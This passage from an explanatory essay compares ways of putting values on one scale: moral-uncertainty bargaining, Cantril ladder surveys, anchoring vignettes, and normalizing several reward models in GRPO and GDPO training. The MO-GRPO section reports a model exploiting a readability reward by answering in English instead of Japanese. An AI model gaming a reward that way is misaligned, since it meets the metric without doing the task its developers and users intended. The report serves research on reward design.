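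The rule's resistance to fanaticism has a drawback. Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the probability-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so large gains count for less. But the logarithm applies to a theory's *expected* gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is torn between giving to the poor and giving to animals. If value is proportional to money, Nash's rule ranks splitting his donation equally with tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy with the coin toss.

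The result also depends on whether we apply the rule to each decision or to a whole plan. In the example with two worlds, bargaining separately in each world splits both budgets evenly. Bargaining over the whole plan gives total utilitarianism everything in the large world and nothing in the small one, as adding on the fixed scale does. Dropping the ideal point therefore doesn't solve the problem of the universe's size. In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favored adding normalized values over bargaining, but they leave the question open in the published version.

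MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend adding as analogous to maximizing expected value, the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) replies that the values of rival moral theories may not share a unit the way the prizes in a casino do. The paper starts from the idea that a theory with a probability of 10% should direct 10% of a person's resources, and claims that a bargaining approach built on this idea eliminates fanaticism.

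Such shares limit Finn's influence without using a maximum or a variance, because he gets a tenth of the budget however many trees he wants. Kaczmarek and colleagues add bargaining because separate spending can be wasteful. In one of their examples, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she funds both causes equally, the effects cancel out, although buying mosquito nets would be better according to both theories. They acknowledge that shares alone give no answer when the options are indivisible. The council could let Finn spend a tenth of its budget on trees, but it would still have to decide whether to build the pool.

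## Rating scales that people anchor themselves

To decide about the pool, the council needs to measure how much residents want it. Offering every resident a series of lotteries would take a long time, so most surveys just ask people for a number. In one widely used question, each person decides for herself what the ends of the scale mean.

In 1960, the psychologists F. P. Kilpatrick and Hadley Cantril published a question that asks people to rate their own lives. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Kilpatrick & Cantril (1960)*, they showed 100 American adults a picture of a ladder and asked which step they were on, with the top standing for the best possible life for that person and the bottom for the worst. The database's *Cantril & Roll (1971)* describes a larger American survey from 1964, in which people first said in their own words what the best and worst lives would be like.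 They also rated their lives as they had been five years earlier and as they expected them to be in five years' time. Cantril called the method self-anchoring.

The polling company Gallup now asks the question in more than 140 countries every year, and the *World Happiness Report* uses the answers to rank countries. Gallup has collected over 2.5 million answers since 2005, according to *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024).

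Health researchers use a similar scale. The EQ-5D questionnaire has questions about five aspects of health and a vertical line on which respondents mark their health today. The line is numbered from 0, for the worst health they can imagine, to 100, for the best. Death has no fixed place on it, unlike on the scale that runs from death to full health.

### What comparing two rungs assumes

If Ana spaces the rungs evenly, her rung divided by ten is her range-normalized score over all the lives she can imagine. Treating her 6 and Ben's 6 as equal therefore assumes, as range normalization does, that everyone's best life is equally good and everyone's worst life is equally bad.

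Suppose we could measure how good any life is for the person living it, and Ana's and Ben's lives both measure 60. Ana imagines lives that measure from 0 to 80, so she puts herself on rung 7.5 of a ladder from 0 to 10. Ben imagines lives that measure from 0 to 120, so he puts himself on rung 5. If both were on rung 6, Ana's life would measure 48 and Ben's 72. Each rung is worth 8 to Ana and 12 to Ben, so a policy that moves each of them up one rung helps Ben more.

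Even if their imagined lives matched, Ana might be a generous marker who rarely gives anything less than a 7. And if the council wants a scale based on what people can get, it matters whether the lives they imagine are attainable. So there are three separate questions:

- Do people turn their judgments into numbers in the same way?
- Are the best and worst lives they imagine equally good and equally bad?
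- Do the imagined lives match the ones they could actually have?

Most of the research is about how people use numbers.

### Anchoring vignettes

Amartya Sen warned against relying on what people say about their own health. He pointed out that people in Kerala report more illness than people in any other Indian state, even though Kerala has the country's highest literacy and life expectancy. People in Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical services are poor, report very little. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala for the same diseases. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) repeat these comparisons in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*.

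Letting people anchor a rating scale themselves may not make their answers comparable. In some surveys, for example, people name their most liberal and most conservative friends and then place themselves between the two. If some people know more extreme examples than others, their answers still aren't comparable. The whole scale also depends on two extreme cases, which often makes answers less reliable.

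Their alternative is to have everyone rate themselves and the same few imaginary people, who are described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. For a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, the vignettes describe five people without clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

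Suppose a respondent rates *J* vignettes, and her ratings from lowest to highest are *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z_J*. If she gives herself *y*, her recoded answer *C* is

- 1 if *y* < *z*₁,
- 2 if *y* = *z*₁,
- 3 if *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂,
- 4 if *y* = *z*₂,

and so on, up to 2*J* + 1 if *y* is higher than *z_J*. Here is an example with three vignettes and ratings from 0 to 10:

| | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
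|---|---|---|
| Moses | 2 | 1 |
| Jane | 7 | 3 |
| Alison | 9 | 6 |
| Themselves | 6 | 5 |
| Recoded answer | 3 | 5 |

Ana gives herself a higher number than Ben gives himself, but she thinks she has less say than Jane and Ben thinks he has more, so the recoding puts Ben above Ana. If someone gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in an unusual order, the method may give only a range of values. For example, if Ben had given 3 to Moses, Jane and himself, his recoded answer could be 2, 3 or 4.

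An extra vignette is less disruptive than the toxic dump was. If everyone ranks the vignettes in the same order, adding one can break a tie between two people but can't reverse the order of two who weren't tied. It can still change how two groups' averages compare, because each vignette adds two steps at one place on the scale.

King and colleagues also describe a simplified version that keeps distances. It assumes that people rate without random error and that each person's ratings rise in a straight line with the true level. With two vignettes, a respondent's true level is then

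(*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁).

This is the range formula with Moses and Alison as the endpoints. Ana scores (6 − 2)/(9 − 2), or about 0.57, and Ben scores (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. Here, though, the endpoints are equal across people by design, because everyone rates the same two imaginary people. The scores compare only how much say Ana and Ben have, not how much having a say matters to them.

### China and Mexico

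King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones, in surveys that ended in June 2002. Mexican voters had recently removed a long-ruling party in an election that observers considered free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did.

The recoded answers reversed this result. In China, 40% of respondents gave themselves a lower rating than they gave Moses.

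A statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and education gave the same reversal. Its unit is the random error in how people perceive their own say. Without the vignettes, the Chinese respondents seemed to have 0.67 units more say than the Mexicans, and with them 0.36 units less. In the model, the estimates differ because the two groups switched from one answer to the next at different levels of influence. Chinese respondents switched from "no say" to "little say" at a level about one unit lower than Mexicans did.

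The result fits what we know about the two countries, but King and colleagues had no independent measurement of political influence to check it against. They also chose the countries for being very different, so we can't infer from the reversal how often vignettes change a conclusion. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organization that compares charities by their effects on well-being, reviewed studies that use several methods to correct for differences in scale use. It reports that these differences are usually too small to reverse the direction of an effect, but that researchers have rarely checked whether the methods agree.

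### The two assumptions and how they fare

The method assumes response consistency, meaning that a person uses the answers the same way for herself as for the people in the vignettes. Someone who feels inferior to others might violate this assumption by requiring more influence before crediting herself with "a lot of say" than before crediting Alison with it.

It also assumes vignette equivalence, which means that, apart from random error, everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the same thing. This fails if some people take Alison's story to be about elections and others take it to be about personal connections. King and colleagues found another example when they considered describing a very healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. In some translations, people they interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far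 must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only five.

In the Chinese and Mexican data, the estimated levels of the five vignettes were in the intended order, from Alison at the top to Moses at the bottom. This is some evidence that people understood them as intended. But the model assumes that each vignette has the same level in both countries, so the order can't rule out, for example, that Chinese respondents saw more influence in all five stories than Mexican respondents did.

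A better test compares the corrected answers with a physical measurement. King and colleagues asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone they knew from across the road, and gave a random half of them an eye test. The eye test result is the distance at which a person with normal sight would see as well as the respondent does at six metres, so a higher number means worse sight. The average was 10.8 metres in China and 8.0 in Slovakia. The uncorrected answers showed almost no difference between the countries (0.01 units, with a standard error of 0.05). After correction with vignettes, the answers showed worse sight in China by 0.46 units.

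The vignettes therefore recovered a real difference that the plain answers did not show. But the eye test and the corrected answers use different units, so comparing them confirms the direction of the difference, not its size.

Later tests gave mixed results. In 2011, Arthur van Soest and colleagues found that vignettes brought Irish students' descriptions of their own drinking closer to the number of drinks they reported. That year, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested the method on older people in England, using detailed measures of physical and mental functioning. They rejected both of the method's assumptions, though a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

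Vignettes are probably less reliable for well-being than for eyesight. The economist Angus Deaton objected that people may be unable to imagine a life very different from their own. They may also fill in missing details from their own circumstances. If Ana pictures Moses with a loving family because she has one, and Ben pictures him without one, they aren't rating the same person.

### Calibrating with grey circles

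Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, avoid some of these problems by asking about things unrelated to anyone's life. For example, they ask people to rate how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so if one person consistently gives higher numbers than another, the two probably use the scale differently.

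The study's participants were 3,358 Americans who were recruited through an online work platform in 2022 and passed quality checks. Each person answered 33 questions about well-being and 18 calibration questions. Nine of the calibration questions were about circles, curved lines and the sizes of regions on a map, and the other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information and crime.

Their model describes each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The shifter measures how far her answers lie above or below the average person's, and the stretcher measures how much she spreads them out. If the average person would rate a life at *w*, this person's rating, leaving out random errors, is

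60 + shifter + stretcher × (*w* − 60).

The 60 is rounded from 59.9, the estimated point on the scale around which people's answers spread out. The formula is a positive affine transformation, so each respondent in effect chooses her own zero and unit. The calibration questions are meant to reveal these choices.

The differences were large. Shifters had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. A life that the average person would rate at 80 gets a 92 from someone with a stretcher of 1.6 and a 68 from someone with a stretcher of 0.4. These differences are partly stable habits. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 55% of the variation in shifters and 89% of the variation in stretchers persisted.

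People who rated the circles, lines and regions higher also tended to rate their lives higher, with a correlation of 0.12. For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39. It may be larger because vignettes capture more of how people rate their lives, or because respondents imagine the described situations as being like their own. Benjamin and colleagues told people to assume that everything else in their lives stayed the same. When a later survey asked about other people's lives instead, the correlations were nearly identical, so the instruction made little difference.

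To check the method, they asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. After correction, the standardized association between the two, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, rose from 0.49 to 0.85. For weight, the association rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The improvement is encouraging, but not all of it is evidence about scale use, because the correction also removes random error from the spread of the ratings. That alone would raise the figure even if everyone used the scale in the same way.

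The correction matters less for groups than for individuals. Characteristics such as age, income and education explain only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers, so most of the differences are between people within the same group. The correction made little difference to Benjamin and colleagues' estimates of how life satisfaction varies with these characteristics, but more to their estimates for anxiety. The correction also cut the estimated variance of people's well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error, and the rest from removing differences in scale use.

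An arbitrator comparing Ana with Ben can't rely on group averages. But correcting one person's answer means dividing by her estimated stretcher, and even with 18 calibration questions this estimate has a typical standard error of 0.27. Suppose Ana rates her life at 90, and her estimated shifter and stretcher are 0 and 1. If her true stretcher is one standard error lower, the average person would rate her life at 101, which is above the top of the scale. If it is one standard error higher, that rating would be 84. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individual answers. They instead estimate averages and other statistics for groups.

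In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) calls the small changes in the life satisfaction results good news for the field if they hold more widely. He asks whether the changes would be as small in other cultures and in long-running national surveys. Questions about circles also capture only part of the differences in how people use scales. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a person's general habits account for about three fifths of these differences, while the rest depend on the subject of the question.

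Some people also use scales in ways that a shifter and a stretcher can't describe. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that many respondents use only a few prominent numbers on the scale. Education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. As a result, earlier studies underestimated how much income contributes to life satisfaction.

The steps may also be unequal, even if everyone uses the scale the same way. Going from 4 to 5 could be a bigger improvement than going from 8 to 9. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025) reports experiments in which people used scales with only mildly unequal steps. It then repeats more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to see how much such departures from equal steps matter. The direction of an effect rarely changed, but the relative sizes of effects became unreliable, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add ratings across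 people.

### What people imagine at the ends

Even a perfect correction for scale use wouldn't make the ladder's endpoints equal. If Ben can imagine a far better life than Ana can, he puts himself on a lower rung, but he has no reason to rate a grey circle differently. Vignettes don't fully solve this problem, because the top of the ladder is the best possible life for the person being rated. When Ben rates Moses, he has to imagine the best possible life for Moses, which may be nothing like the best possible life for Ben.

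Nilsson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to one of five versions of the question. After rating their lives, participants described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words they used were about power or money. The share fell to about 11% without the ladder image and to 7% when the references to a bottom and a top were also removed. It was lowest, at about 5%, when the top stood for the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one.

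So the ladder makes people think more about status and wealth, although most of the words were about other things even in the original version. Ladder ratings were also more strongly linked to people's sense of their own social status than ratings on the other four versions. A country's low average may therefore partly reflect how its people see their place in a hierarchy.

These findings make it less plausible that everyone imagines the same kind of life, but they don't measure how good the imagined lives are. One person may picture a mansion and another a close family, and the two lives may be equally good for the people who picture them.

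Nilsson and colleagues also asked which rung people would prefer to be on. Fewer than a third chose the top, and the average was 8.4. Without the ladder image, the average was 8.9. This conflicts with range normalization, which gives the highest score to whatever a person most prefers. It also weakens any defense of the ladder that uses Hausman's argument that people at the top of their preferences are equally well off, since most respondents didn't prefer the top rung. If Ana would rather be on rung 8 than rung 10, a council that adds up rungs would still count a move from 8 to 10 as a gain for her. She may think of the top as extreme wealth that she doesn't want, or she may not aim for the best possible life. *The Garden and the Orchestra* adds that the ladder metaphor relies on the view that higher is always better, which may not be universal.

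The bottom of the ladder is no clearer. In a pilot survey of 128 British people, the Happier Lives Institute asked at what level of life satisfaction they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead. The average answer was 1.3 out of 10. Earlier surveys, each with fewer than 80 people, gave averages between about 0.6 and 2.5.

As with QALYs, the position of the point equivalent to being dead matters when we compare improving lives with extending them. Suppose one programme raises 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year, and another gives 100 people at level 6 an extra year of life. The first is worth 200 points. The second is worth 600 if being dead is equivalent to 0, 470 if it is equivalent to 1.3, and 100 if it is equivalent to 5. The Happier Lives Institute doesn't claim that its small pilot settles which number to use.

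### Imagined and attainable lives

People can imagine lives they can't have, as Cleo does when she longs for the extinct butterfly. They can also fail to imagine a life that is attainable. Someone who has been in pain since childhood may be unable to imagine life without it, so a new treatment could give her a better life than the best one she had in mind when she placed herself on the ladder.

The council could ask residents where on the ladder they would be after each project. Suppose they answer as follows:

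| Project | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Library | 5.7 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| Pool | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

If we add up the rungs, the pool wins, because Ben's answers cover two rungs and Ana's only one. Ben seems to have twice as much at stake. He may, but he may instead spread his numbers out more or imagine a narrower range of lives, so that each of his rungs is worth less. Calibration questions can help detect a habit of spreading numbers out, but not whether Ben has more at stake or just imagines a narrower range of lives.

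If we rescale each person's answers to run from 0 for their worst project to 1 for their best, the library wins by 1.2 to 1.0, as it did with lotteries. Rescaling removes the effects of Ana's and Ben's shifters and stretchers without any calibration questions. It also removes the effect of how wide a range of lives they imagine, as long as each of them imagines the same endpoints for all three projects. But it also removes any real difference in how much is at stake for them, and we can't show that this is fair by surveying how people use numbers.

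Random error is a more practical difficulty. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that one kind of error alone, which mostly varies from answer to answer, has a standard deviation of about 16 points on their scale from 0 to 100. Ana rates the park one rung, or 10 points, above the pool. If errors of that size follow a bell curve and affect her two answers independently, she will rate the pool above the park about a third of the time. Rating the projects side by side would probably make her more consistent. The council could also ask her several times, or ask her to choose between lotteries instead.

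## Putting several reward models on one scale

AI developers face a similar problem because they often train a language model on several scores at once, such as scores for correctness, readability and how much people like a reply. Some of these scores come from reward models and others from simple checks. To add them up, the developer has to decide how many points of readability make up for a wrong answer.

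### Scores without a common unit

Many reward models learn from comparisons. Judges see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. As He and Maghsudi (2025) explain in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, training then maximizes the average of

log sigmoid(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the reply the judge preferred, *y*₂ the other reply and *r* the reward model's score. The function sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

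This formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If we add 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt and subtract 100 from the score of every reply to another, the formula gives the same results. A reward model of this kind therefore has a separate arbitrary zero for each prompt, whereas Ana's utilities have only one. A poem that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily a better reply than a recipe that scores 1 on another.

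The scores measure how often judges prefer one reply to another, but a developer combining them needs to know how much the difference matters. A difference of 1 means that judges prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Suppose one reward model is trained on judgments about spelling and another on judgments about honesty. If 99% of judges prefer the correctly spelled reply, the gap in spelling scores is 4.6. If 65% prefer the more honest reply, the gap in honesty scores is 0.6. Adding the scores would make the spelling mistake count about seven times as much as the dishonesty because judges agree more about spelling, whether or not they care more about it.

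Other scores have whatever scale their designers chose. For example, a format check may score an answer 0 or 1, while a content check scores it from −3 to 3.

### Four ways to rescale

In the table, *r* is an output's raw score from one reward model.

| Method | Rescaled score | What sets the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | *wr* | The developer's choice of *w* |
| Minimum–maximum scaling | (*r* − *min*) / (*max* − *min*) | The most extreme scores in some set of outputs |
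| Standardization | (*r* − μ) / σ | The spread of scores over some set of outputs |
| Sigmoid | sigmoid(α(*r* − *T*)) | A target *T* and a steepness α |

Fixed weights are the simplest method, but they often don't have the effect the developer intended. *Decomposer*, a 2026 paper on turning sheet music into computer programs, notes that a reward with a high variance can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. Each raw score equals μ + σ*z*, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and *z* is the standardized score. The means don't affect which output has the highest total, so adding raw scores amounts to adding standardized scores, each weighted by the standard deviation of its raw score. If the standard deviation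 for readability is five times that for accuracy, readability gets five times the weight.

Minimum–maximum scaling is range normalization with a different source for the anchors. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, take the anchors from each reward model's highest and lowest scores in the training data. A user states how much each objective matters with weights that add up to 1. For each objective with weight ω, they calculate

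*min* + ω(*max* − *min*),

and draw a line from the ideal point through the point with these coordinates. They then fine-tune a model on replies close to this line, chosen from those that few or no others in the data beat on every objective. If the weights are equal, the line runs from the ideal point to the list of minimums, so it is the line that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses.

Because each prompt's zero is arbitrary, pooling scores across prompts can inflate the range. Suppose the replies to one prompt score between 0 and 2 and the replies to another between 10 and 12. The range over the whole dataset is 12, although the choice of reply never changes the score by more than 2. Normalizing by this range gives the objective a sixth of the weight it would get if we used the range within each prompt. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't correct this, because they contain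 no information about the gap between prompts.

A sigmoid flattens high scores, so doing extremely well on one objective can't make up for failing on another. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train language models that redesign drug molecules. A property that just reaches its target scores 0.5, and the curve's steepness, α, depends on the improvement the designers require. If α is 5 divided by that improvement, the original molecule scores 0.007 and one that improves by twice the required amount scores 0.993. Like the curve for Finn's trees, a sigmoid changes which gambles look best. Flattening high scores is defensible if a drug only needs to be safe enough, but the method requires a meaningful target for every score.

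Gao and colleagues then take the geometric mean of the rescaled scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean ranks outputs in the same order as the product of the scores. The method is therefore Nash's rule with 0 as the disagreement point, but applied to each output separately instead of to a policy's expected scores.

### GRPO and GDPO

Standardization has attracted the most attention because it is already part of a popular training method. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the current model write a group of outputs for each prompt. If *R* is an output's total reward, its advantage is

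*A* = (*R* − mean of *R* in the group) / (standard deviation of *R* in the group).

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then standardize the sum.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method, published in January 2026, standardizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

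*A* = (*r*₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + (*r*ₙ − μₙ)/σₙ.

Suppose two rewards each score two outputs as either 0 or 1. If a reward gives both outputs the same score, its standardized scores are both 0.

| Difference between the outputs | Sums of rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second is better on one reward | (0, 1) or (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| The second is better on both | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) |
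| Each is better on one | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

GRPO makes no distinction between an output that is better in one way and an output that is better in two. GDPO gives the second case twice the advantage. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which turns 1 and 2 into 0.71 and 1.41.)

A final step standardizes the advantages again, over all outputs for all prompts in a training batch. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. If half the groups in a batch have advantages of (−1, 1) and half have (−2, 2), the batch's standard deviation is 1.58, so the advantages become ±0.63 and ±1.26, and the ratio between them stays the same. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

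Liu and colleagues also describe three outputs that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The sums are all 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of 0, and they claim that GDPO doesn't. This seems to be a mistake. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the standardized scores cancel when the two rewards have equal weight. The same happens with any two equally weighted rewards that add up to the same total for every output.

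The methods differ when the sums are almost equal. Suppose three outputs score (0.50, 0.50), (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18) on two rewards. The sums are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.00. GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation and gives advantages of −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, so it strongly favours the second output because of a difference of 0.05. GDPO gives −0.06, 0.03 and 0.03. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem that GRPO can magnify noise when one reward tends to fall as another rises.

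### Results for GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In the first, small language models learned to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version gives different advantages to the reward sums (0, 1) and (0, 2), but the model never learned the format.

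The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with GDPO | Too long with GRPO | Too long with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
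| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five sets of problems and three models, GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one. So the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but is too strong for accuracy. Both methods lowered accuracy on AIME, because the models had to write much shorter answers than before.

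The third task added a reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, both methods passed 65.6% of the tests on one set of programming problems, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers (15.8% against 19.3%) and fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%).

### MO-GRPO

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed standardizing each reward within the group, without the batch step. They prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each of *K* rewards has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage. Under GRPO, the correlation is instead the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO and 0.71 each under MO-GRPO. A positive affine transformation of a reward leaves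 MO-GRPO's ranking of outputs unchanged.

In one experiment, they trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. With GRPO, the model learned to answer in English, which the readability formula scored highly because the text contained no difficult Japanese words. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 69% of the time.

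Fixing a bad reward removed most of this failure. In a Chinese version of the task, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. After Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for using the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preference rates were close, at 72% and 74%. So standardization can limit the damage from a reward the model has learned to exploit, but it doesn't correct the reward.

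MO-GRPO can also limit progress. One test combined a reward model that tends to favour long replies with a reward for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's score from the reward model from 5.55 to 5.81, while the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO changed neither by much. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two equally important rewards conflict. That judgement depends on the weights, and they acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when one objective is safety and another is style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

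### Independent results

Several groups have since used GDPO for other purposes, with mixed results.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without giving them correct answers. They used one reward for answers that agreed with the model's other answers and another for answers the model was confident about. When they added the rewards before standardizing, the confidence reward affected training about ten times as much as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. Standardizing each reward first fixed this, but training still broke down after about 240 steps unless they added another safeguard.

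Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, rewarded a model for accuracy and for writing many tokens at once. When they didn't standardize the two rewards separately, training was slower and noisier, and the best results were worse. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, rewarded image captions for correctness, coverage and style, and report gains over GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons with a checklist that tests whether an image matches its description. Training on both with GDPO improved both scores, and it raised the checklist score more than training on the checklist alone.

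The clearest result against GDPO comes from Gao and colleagues' work on molecules. A molecule counts as a success if it improves the properties that need improving and preserves the others. When they averaged the scores for different properties, training lowered the success rate from 33.7% to 24.2% with GRPO and 9.5% with GDPO. When they used a sigmoid and combined the scores in a way that emphasized the worst one, the rates were 48.9% with GRPO and 47.0% with GDPO. In this case, how they combined the scores mattered far more than whether they standardized before or after adding. In an average, a large gain on one property can offset a loss on another, whichever unit we use.

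Bai and colleagues found that GDPO beat GRPO on following instructions (78.6% against 76.5%) but did worse on a mathematics test (58.5% against 60.2%) and on creative writing (24.0% against 26.1%). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a method that puts correctness first. This evidence is weaker because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory.

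The results support the claim that adding raw scores is risky when their spreads differ greatly, but they don't establish that standardizing within each group is the best alternative. Ichihara and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which they calculated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and kept them fixed. The model didn't exploit the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They concluded that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

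### What standardizing per prompt hides

When we standardize within a group, a reward that varies by 0.01 counts as much as one that varies by 1. Suppose a model writes two replies to a question about medication and two to a request for a poem.

| Prompt | Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Total, standardized per prompt | Total, one unit for both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Cautious | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.40 |
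| Medication | Dangerous | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0 | −1.40 |
| Poem | Blank page | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | −1.40 |
| Poem | Good poem | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |

GDPO scores the cautious and dangerous replies equally, because a gain of 0.01 in helpfulness cancels a loss of 1.00 in safety. The blank page ties with the good poem for the opposite reason. Training on these groups would teach the model nothing, although one reply to each prompt is clearly better. The batch step can't break the ties, because it multiplies every advantage by the same factor and has no information about how much each reward varied.

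This is narrow normalization with a group of outputs as the menu, so it faces the same objection as Lockhart's principle.

The last column still compares replies within each prompt but uses the same unit for both prompts. We subtract each prompt's mean to remove the arbitrary zeros, then divide by the square root of the average variance within prompts, which is 0.35 for each reward. The choice of reply then depends mainly on safety for the medication question and on helpfulness for the poem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise averaged variance over decisions. Adding the raw scores would also pick the right replies here, but only because the two scales happen to match. If we multiplied every helpfulness score by 1,000, the raw sum would favor the dangerous reply.

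As a partial safeguard, developers using GDPO add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, so that a reward with almost no variation doesn't produce enormous scores. In the medication example, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.005. A constant of 0.01 would reduce its standardized scores from 1 to 0.33, while a constant of one millionth would hardly change them. A large constant therefore limits the influence of rewards that barely vary, but the developer has to choose it in the units of each reward, and standardization was supposed to make that unnecessary.

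A single unusual output can also receive much of the weight. If only one of 16 outputs is correct, its standardized score is 3.9 and the others get −0.26 each, so it accounts for half of the total size of the scores. Bai and colleagues reduce this effect with a mixture of ranks and distances. They sort the outputs by score and shrink each gap to

log(1 + *gap* / (β × *spread*)),

where *spread* is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles over the whole batch and β controls how strongly large gaps shrink. They use these gaps to place the outputs on a bell curve. Small differences between outputs survive, and one extreme output can't push all the others together.

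Bai and colleagues also correct for rewards that measure nearly the same thing. If two of three reward models both penalize length, adding standardized scores counts length twice, much as listing copies of an option changed the town's averages. To avoid this, they make the scores approximately uncorrelated before adding them. On the smaller of two models, their full method did better than GDPO on instructions (83.6% against 78.6%) but worse on creative writing (21.5% against 24.0%).

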